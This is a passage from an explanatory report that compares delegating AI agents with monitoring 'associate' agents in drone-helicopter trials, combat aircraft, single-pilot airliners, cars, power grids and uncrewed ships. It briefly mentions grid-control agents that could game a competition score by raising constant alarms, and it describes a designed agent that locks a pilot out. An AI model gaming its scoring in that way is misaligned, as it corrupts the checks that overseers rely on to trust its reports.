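Another Munich trial tested the combined design with seven helicopter pilots, who formed four crews and flew five missions with three drones. Each drone had a delegate on board, and an associate in the cockpit proposed revisions to the plan when the situation changed.

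| What changed | Proposals | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new threat appeared | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| The mission objective changed | 20 | 18 | 90% |

The helicopter spent more than 90% of its flight time over ground that had already been reconnoitred. This result is more useful than the pilots' approval would be, because keeping the drones ahead of the helicopter was part of the job. It shows that crews can do that job while using the two kinds of agent together. But the crews flew no missions without the agents, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse with delegates alone or with neither kind of agent. If the missions left plenty of time for reconnaissance, a crew with simpler equipment might also have reached 90%.

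The acceptance figures are even harder to interpret. The crews accepted 36 of the 45 proposals, or 80%. That could mean most of the proposals were good, or that the crews did not check them closely. If an associate makes 50 proposals, 40 good and 10 bad, a crew that judges every one correctly accepts 40, or 80%. A crew that accepts 80% at random also accepts about 40, but about eight of those are bad, and it rejects about eight good ones.

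The seven refusals after new threats show that the crews did not simply accept everything, but a crew may also refuse a good proposal because it has already started on its own solution or has no time to read the associate's. Acceptance was higher after a change of objective (90%) than after a new threat (72%), and proposals may be harder to check after a change of objective. A crew can often see on the map whether a detour avoids a threat, but when the objective changes it may have no plan of its own to compare with the associate's. With so few proposals, however, the difference in acceptance could easily be chance.

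Researchers could settle the matter by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with sound ones and recording which ones the crews accepted. They could also ask independent experts to judge the plans afterwards.

Giving pilots more information for checking an associate's actions seems to help. In another simulator experiment, a planning associate displayed information to help operators notice, understand and anticipate its interventions. Their awareness and performance improved, but their ratings of trust did not measurably change. Military pilots tried a different planning agent at several levels of automation in a helicopter simulator. Performance was better at a higher level, but the pilots were somewhat less aware. A crew can therefore complete a mission more successfully while becoming less able to judge the agent's next proposal.

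Trials can include a condition without the agents. In one experiment, 28 military personnel completed ten missions, alternating between working with and without a support system that prompted them to switch tasks and allowed flexible task allocation. With the system, they performed better relative to their workload, and team communication improved. The benefits varied by role and team, which is a reason to be careful with averages from only four helicopter crews. A gain in performance relative to workload also does not necessarily mean better results, because people may find the same result easier to achieve.

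### When people and AI do worse together

In many experiments outside aviation, people working with AI did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone.

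Two of the experiments illustrate how this can happen:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Across the meta-analysis, combinations likewise tended to gain when people were better than the AI and lose when the AI was better, probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore advice about it. Combinations also did worse on average in tasks that required a decision, as crews must make when they respond to an associate's proposal.

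The right acceptance rate in the helicopter trial therefore depends on whether the crews or the associate planned better. The crews' nine refusals may have made the missions worse if the associate was the better planner, and some of their 36 acceptances may have done so if the crews were. To find out, researchers would need to know how well the crews and the associate each perform alone.

Comparing the joint system with AI alone matters less in a cockpit than in a test with hotel reviews. The Munich notation requires a human to set the objective, and current law generally requires a pilot, so an airline or air force cannot simply choose AI alone when it performs better. It has more reason to compare the joint system with a crew using conventional equipment, and on that comparison the meta-analysis favours using AI. However, most of the experiments in the meta-analysis concern help with separate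 judgements, whereas an associate may stay silent for most of a flight and choose which problems to raise. The evidence also does not show what happens when a second agent is added to the first.

### What a second agent costs

Two agents can give conflicting advice. When an air-defence site appears on the drone's route, the delegate may offer a northern detour because it is shorter, while the associate suggests a southern one because two targets lie that way. The pilot has to choose between the agents as well as deal with the site. A designer can avoid this by sending the delegate's proposals to the associate, which then shows the pilot a single recommendation. But the pilot loses an independent second opinion, and the delegate has to report directly to the pilot again whenever the associate is switched off.

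Adding an associate also increases the number of connections. A pilot with three drones as delegates has three connections. An associate adds one with the pilot and, if it can command the drones, one with each drone, for a total of seven. In general, *n* delegates need *n* connections without an associate and 2*n* + 1 with one that can command them. The pilot directly handles only *n* + 1 of these, but engineers have to test them all, including what happens when the pilot and the associate send different orders to the same drone.

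Pilots also have to learn when each agent will act. Dudek and Schulte's officers learned to use a reconnaissance delegate in about 45 minutes, while the crews in Brand and Schulte's trial trained for about two days on a system with both delegate and associate agents. The second group also had to fly a helicopter and had much harder missions, so the associate does not explain the whole difference. Still, a fair comparison should give a crew without an associate the same training time to practise catching its own mistakes.

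Errors also become harder to trace. If the drone enters closed airspace on its way round the site, the associate may have suggested a bad detour, the delegate may have planned a good one badly, or the pilot may have changed it before accepting. Engineers can find the cause later if the system records who sent each command and what plan each agent was using. During the flight, though, the pilot may see only that the drone has gone the wrong way. If the pilot switches off the associate when the fault is in the delegate, the drone will keep making the same mistake, and the associate won't be able to catch it.

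## Where does each design fit?

People have to test, learn to use and monitor every agent in a control system, so a designer needs a reason to include one. Whether a delegate or an associate is worth that effort depends on features of the work that the designer can examine before building anything.

### How much work there is, and how fast it goes wrong

Delegation suits an operator who has more processes to run than one person can attend to. A pilot who steers a drone by hand has to attend to it almost continuously. A delegate lets the pilot run more drones because it lengthens the time each one can go without attention. An associate can point out which drone to deal with first, but the pilot still has to do the work, so each drone needs attention just as often.

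An unreliable data link also favours delegation, because only software on the vehicle can act during an outage. How much this matters depends on how long the vehicle can safely go without a command. A drone that can circle for an hour in a quiet area can easily go five minutes without a link, while one flying low between air-defence sites may not be able to go ten seconds safely. If the operator is on board, as in an airliner or a car, the link hardly affects the choice.

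The designer also has to compare the time before damage occurs with the time the operator needs to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. The drone pilot in the earlier example needed 70 seconds for this. If a threat is ten minutes away, the pilot will probably find it unaided, and a delegate can report it and wait for orders. If it is 90 seconds away, an associate is much more useful, because the pilot has time to solve the problem only if they notice it promptly. If it is five seconds away, only an automatic response can help, and somebody has to authorise it beforehand. Ground-collision avoidance works on this timescale without any model of the pilot's thinking, so a simple automatic function may be better than either kind of agent.

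### Overload or error

A delegate helps most when overload is the main hazard. But it would carry out a wrong order, so an associate helps more when the main hazard is the operator's mistakes.

The two hazards are hard to separate, since overloaded people make more mistakes. SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from a European project on digital assistants in aviation, cites estimates that human error accounts for 60 to 90% of major accidents and incidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. These estimates alone don't justify putting an associate in every control room. SafeTeam notes that people often err because of poor system design or inadequate support from their organisation, and that the same action can succeed in one situation and cause an accident in another. The estimates also leave out accidents that people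 prevented, as when an airliner's crew landed it on the Hudson River in 2009.

A designer therefore needs to know what was happening before the errors. If pilots enter wrong routes mainly while they are answering the radio, it may be better to delegate some of their other work or redesign the route display. If they also enter wrong routes in quiet periods, the case for an associate is stronger.

### What each design needs in order to work

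A delegate's limits must be well known because the operator will often be looking elsewhere when it fails. If its developers know that it photographs buildings reliably but confuses lorries with buses, the pilot can delegate the photography and count the lorries personally. When an agent's limits are unknown, an associate that only gives advice is safer, because the operator still does the task and can ignore the advice. The limits of an associate that can override the operator must be the best known of all, because it acts when the operator is least able to check it.

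An associate also needs to sense what the operator intends and has noticed. This is easiest when the operator sits in one place, works through controls that record every input, and has few good reasons to depart from the plan. Where software can't sense these things, delegation has an advantage because the operator states the intention when giving the order.

Finally, operators who may have to take over need to keep the skill to do so. An associate leaves the task with them, so they stay in practice. They lose that practice when a delegate does the task, though simulator training can replace some of it. This criterion matters less if nobody could take over, as with a drone too far away to fly by hand.

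These criteria can conflict, and some are closer to requirements than preferences. If one person cannot run all the processes, the work needs delegates or more people, no matter how well an associate performs. An associate cannot time its help if software cannot sense the operator's state, even when the operator makes many mistakes. A combined design makes sense when the work needs delegates, the operator's mistakes are still dangerous, and software can detect at least some of them.

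### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, in flight. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot sent broad tactical instructions, and the drone's onboard software determined how to carry them out. The drone performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Trevithick (2026) reports in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit For The First Time* that F-22s will be the first crewed aircraft to direct these drones in service.

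A second model, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, has flown for more than four hours while a person at a ground console sent it mission-level commands, according to a company statement that Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. In December 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit) described a test in which the aircraft launched an air-to-air missile. Both manufacturers received production contracts in June, and the Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032.

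These aircraft use delegation, and the criteria support that choice. A fighter pilot cannot fly several jets at once, and an enemy may jam the link to them. In the Munich simulator trials, one pilot could manage several uncrewed aircraft by giving them tasks. In the October flight, a pilot gave such orders from a real F-22, but to only one drone, so the flight does not show how many drones a pilot could supervise in combat.

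The criteria also favour a limited associate in the fighter's cockpit. In Mund's trials, pilots forgot to confirm tasks they believed they had given. An associate could catch such slips without estimating the pilot's workload, because the system records that the task is still unconfirmed. Broader monitoring produced false alarms in Schwerd and Schulte's trials and is less ready for use.

Overrides are a poor fit here because fighter pilots deliberately take risks that would be mistakes in most other work. An associate that turned a drone away from every missile site could ruin an attack on one of them. ExecutiveGov's account of the October test describes the pilot's orders and the drone's software but no agent that monitors the pilot, so the test seems to have lacked an associate that checks orders.

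### Airliners with fewer pilots

A lone airline pilot still controls a single process, but has no colleague to share the work and catch mistakes. NASA's concept for such flights divides that colleague's job among several people and agents. In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, Shively, Brandt and colleagues describe a pilot on board, a dispatcher who follows many flights from the ground, and a ground pilot who can join a flight in trouble and control the aircraft remotely if necessary.

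In one example, an aircraft has a fuel leak. Automation on board detects that the tanks are out of balance and alerts the pilot and the dispatcher. The pilot asks an agent to find the cause and then to manage the fuel. The agent opens the connection between the two sides and turns off the right-hand pumps, so that the aircraft uses fuel from the leaking left tank. The dispatcher has other software plan a diversion. The pilot inspects the plan, agrees to it, and tells the agent to arrange the diversion with air traffic control and carry it out. Apart from the first alert, the agents act on request, so this is mainly a delegation design.

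The roles reverse when the pilot becomes the danger. In another example, a lone pilot approaching Washington disconnects the autopilot at 424 feet and turns towards the White House, less than 30 seconds away. The agent warns the pilot, then locks the pilot out and corrects the course if the pilot does not turn back in time. Shively and colleagues describe this as the agent supervising the pilot. The dispatcher can return control to the pilot, but would have only seconds to judge whether the agent was right. A false lockout so close to the ground could be disastrous, so the agent's limits would have to be known extremely well. No one flew these worked examples as trials.

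The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has examined a smaller step called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested the idea with nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each crew flew two scenarios, one in which a passenger became seriously ill and one with a double hydraulic failure, and both problems began while the first officer was alone. After returning, the captain was supposed to wait until 15 minutes after the first officer's call before helping with decisions, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

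In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer chose another airport and diverted without waiting for the captain. Four of those decisions were wrong enough that the crew corrected them once the captain was back on duty. Waiting also caused problems. After the hydraulic failure, one first officer flew on towards Iceland until the captain could take part, although the aircraft's warning system indicated that the crew should land as soon as possible. Another first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because a warning sounded. The study was not designed to measure how often such things would happen, and it was too small to do so.

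An associate looks well suited to these problems. The pilots had minutes to choose an airport and lacked a second opinion. Several asked for a system that would recommend airports based on the weather and the aircraft's landing performance. But it would have to make recommendations unprompted to help a first officer who was already confident about the wrong airport.

An associate that replaced the sleeping pilot would also have to notice if the pilot at the controls fell ill. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, cite a simulation study in which a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect this. The sensor systems they examined were slower and less accurate, especially when a pilot was only partly incapacitated. Software could instead look for illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot may not need to make any inputs during a long cruise.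 The aircraft also can't rely on the sleeping pilot immediately, because sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes after waking.

The report concludes that nobody can currently demonstrate that eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots on duty. Manufacturers had not disclosed details of their planned systems, so the finding applies only to the cockpits and sensors the researchers could assess. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that the agency has postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. EASA now wants evidence first that new cockpit aids help in normal two-pilot flights. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that in September 2026 the agency was also moving towards AI requirements for particular areas of aviation.

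The criteria lead to the same order of work in airliners. Airline pilots already delegate much of the flying to autopilots, and an associate would add a check on the pilots' decisions. Trials such as DARWIN are testing parts of an associate. A two-pilot cockpit is a good place to develop one because the second pilot's corrections show what the associate has missed. If the second pilot keeps catching such errors, the airline has evidence that it needs both the second pilot and the associate. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep while the other relies on cockpit automation that is largely available now. This would remove the human check before anyone has shown that software can replace it.

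### Cars

Toyota calls the two designs "Chauffeur" and "Guardian". In Chauffeur, the car drives itself. In Guardian, a person drives, and the car steps in when it predicts a crash. The two designs can share most of their sensors and software, so a manufacturer chooses between them mainly by deciding who drives.

Guardian is a simpler associate than the Munich ones. It does not need information about why the driver is making the journey, because hardly any journey has a purpose that justifies a crash. It also has much less time. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres per second, so a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake will have travelled 70 metres before the car starts to slow. There is seldom time to go from an alert to a suggestion to an override, so Guardian has to blend its steering and braking with the driver's, or act at once.

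For a car that relies on a human driver, most of the criteria favour Guardian. The driver controls only one vehicle, without a data link, and inattention is a major hazard. A fixed camera can monitor the driver's face. Drivers also need to keep their skill if they may have to take over from the car.

The Chauffeur design fits where the car never needs the person inside to intervene suddenly. Waymo's driverless taxis, which were carrying paying passengers in several American cities by 2025, use this design. They operate only in areas the company has prepared for, and remote staff can give guidance when a car's software cannot determine how to proceed. The company has to know the software's limits well, because a passenger in the back seat cannot make up for them.

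Many cars on sale fall between the two modes. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches and must be ready to take over within seconds. The driver has delegated the driving but still has to catch the machine's failures, with little to do in the meantime. The fatal crashes in Tempe and Key Largo both involved distracted drivers in such cars. Regulators are adding some of an associate's functions. Since July 2026, for example, the European Union has required all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers. The warning can get drivers to look at the road again, but it does not replace the practice they lose when the car does the driving. The criteria favour either leaving the driving to the person, with Guardian as protection, or making the car good enough that the person never has to take over.

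### Power-grid control rooms

Dispatchers in a grid control room keep the electricity flowing through each line within its limit. If a line is about to overload, they can reroute power by changing connections at substations, or order power stations to change their output. AI4REALNET, a European research project that began in 2023, is developing AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic management. The project covers both assistants that recommend actions to the people in charge and agents that act under human supervision. Only the assistants that raise problems without being asked would count as associates.

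The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows why one control room may need different designs for different timescales. Investigators for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found that power began to oscillate across the grid about half an hour before the collapse. Control-room staff took steps that damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. Power stations later began to disconnect, and the final cascade took about half a minute.

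No dispatcher could have worked through a list of suggestions in those last seconds. Automatic protection has to handle events that fast, and in this case it did not stop the collapse. People had time to think in the preceding half hour, when an associate could have simulated each proposed measure and warned that it would raise the voltage. This would have helped only if its model of the grid represented the voltage correctly, a requirement that is easy to identify in hindsight.

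For decisions that take minutes or hours, the criteria favour an associate. Serious emergencies are rare, and dispatchers who leave every overload to an agent may be out of practice when one comes. The agents' limits are also uncertain because their developers train and test them mostly in simulation. A 2021 competition run by the French grid operator RTE addressed this by requiring agents to warn a human when they expected to fail. It limited how often each agent could raise an alarm, so an agent could not protect its score by raising one constantly.

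The software can only partly sense the dispatcher's intentions. It can record every switching command, but it may have no record of what the dispatcher has just agreed by telephone with a neighbouring grid. Its advice should therefore be easy to dismiss. Delegates could still take over routine switching within limits that engineers have tested, particularly as wind and solar power make flows change more often.

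Grid control rooms rely on automatic protection for fast events and on dispatchers for most other decisions. Their software already calculates what would happen if a line or power station failed, and raises an alarm if the result would be unsafe. It does not account for what the dispatcher has noticed or is trying to do. Adding this information would turn an existing tool into an associate without giving an AI agent control of the grid, so current practice is closer to the recommended design here than in aviation.

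### Uncrewed and remotely supervised ships

A person on shore who supervises a fleet of uncrewed vessels is in a similar position to the pilot with several drones, but usually has more time. Two ships six nautical miles apart, heading straight towards each other at 15 knots each, will meet in 12 minutes. In a crowded harbour there may be far less time, and a large ship needs a long distance to stop.

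Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, studied how much to delegate to uncrewed naval vessels on surveillance. They used an eight-level scale, from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 8, where the automation is given a mission and carries it out without further contact. They first built one interface for level 4 and another for level 6. At level 4, the system proposes tasks and the human selects one. At level 6, the human sets goals, and the system creates the tasks and starts the best one. The human can intervene only after that task has started.

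Two experts in naval operations tried both interfaces in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was clearly better throughout. The researchers then designed a pattern that mixed the levels across four stages of a decision:

| Stage | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Gathers, filters and prioritises information | Looks at detailed data when needed |
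| Orient | Interprets the situation and gives its reasons | Checks or refines the interpretation |
| Decide | Ranks possible actions and explains the ranking | Chooses, or creates a different action |
| Act | Carries out routine manoeuvres itself, such as keeping vessels apart | Approves safety-critical or escalating actions |

Two further experts evaluated an interface based on this pattern. Across the evaluations, the experts' preferred level depended on the context and the stage, and none of them wanted one level for the whole decision. That is sensible, because sorting radar contacts and confronting another ship carry very different risks. But the study gives the informed opinions of only four experts and does not measure performance. Van Tuijn and colleagues also warn that operators may lose track of who is in control and trust the system's interpretation too much because they took little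 part in producing it.

In the proposed interaction, the system takes a safety-critical action once the operator approves it or a visible countdown expires. This calls for caution because silence counts as consent, even if the link failed and the operator never received the question. On a ship far from shore, the countdown should start only after the vessel has confirmed that the question reached the operator's screen, and actions such as firing a warning shot should require the operator's explicit approval.

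Every version in the study is a form of delegation, so the study does not show whether an associate would help. The criteria support putting delegates on the vessels because one person supervises several vessels over a link that can fail. They also support having an associate on shore that detects when the operator has overlooked a vessel. The associate's task would be easier than in a cockpit because the operator sits in a fixed place and often has minutes to respond. The naval design has no such associate, but its mixed levels would help the designer decide how much each delegate may do before asking.

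The table applies the criteria to all five settings. Entries marked E rest on experiments in the same setting or a very similar one, and those marked A rest on argument, including expert opinion. The experiments behind an E may show only that the operator needs help, not that the recommended agent provides it.

| Criterion | Combat aircraft | Reduced-crew airliners | Cars with a driver | Grid control rooms | Uncrewed ships |
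|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More processes than one person can attend to | Delegate (E) | Little effect (A) | Little effect (A) | Delegate for routine switching (A) | Delegate (A) |
| Unreliable data link | Delegate (A) | Little effect with a pilot on board (A) | Little effect (A) | Little effect (A) | Delegate (A) |
| Time to damage | Associate for threats over a minute away (A) | Associate for diversions (A) | Immediate automatic action (A) | Associate for minutes, automatic protection for seconds (A) | Associate at sea, delegate in close encounters (A) |
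| Overload or human error | Both (E) | Associate (E) | Associate (A) | Associate (A) | Both (A) |
| How well the agent's limits are known | Delegate for tested tasks (A) | Associate that only advises (A) | Associate, unless the car needs no rescue (A) | Associate that only advises (A) | Delegate for routine manoeuvres (A) |
| Sensing the operator's intent and state | Associate limited to alerts (E) | Not yet good enough to replace a pilot (A) | Associate (A) | Associate whose advice is easy to dismiss (A) | Associate on shore (A) |
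| Operator must keep the skill | Little effect for flying the drones (A) | Associate (A) | Associate (A) | Associate (A) | Depends on whether anyone can take over remotely (A) |
| **Overall** | Delegates with a limited associate | Associate, first with two pilots | Associate | Associate, with automatic protection | Delegates with an associate on shore |
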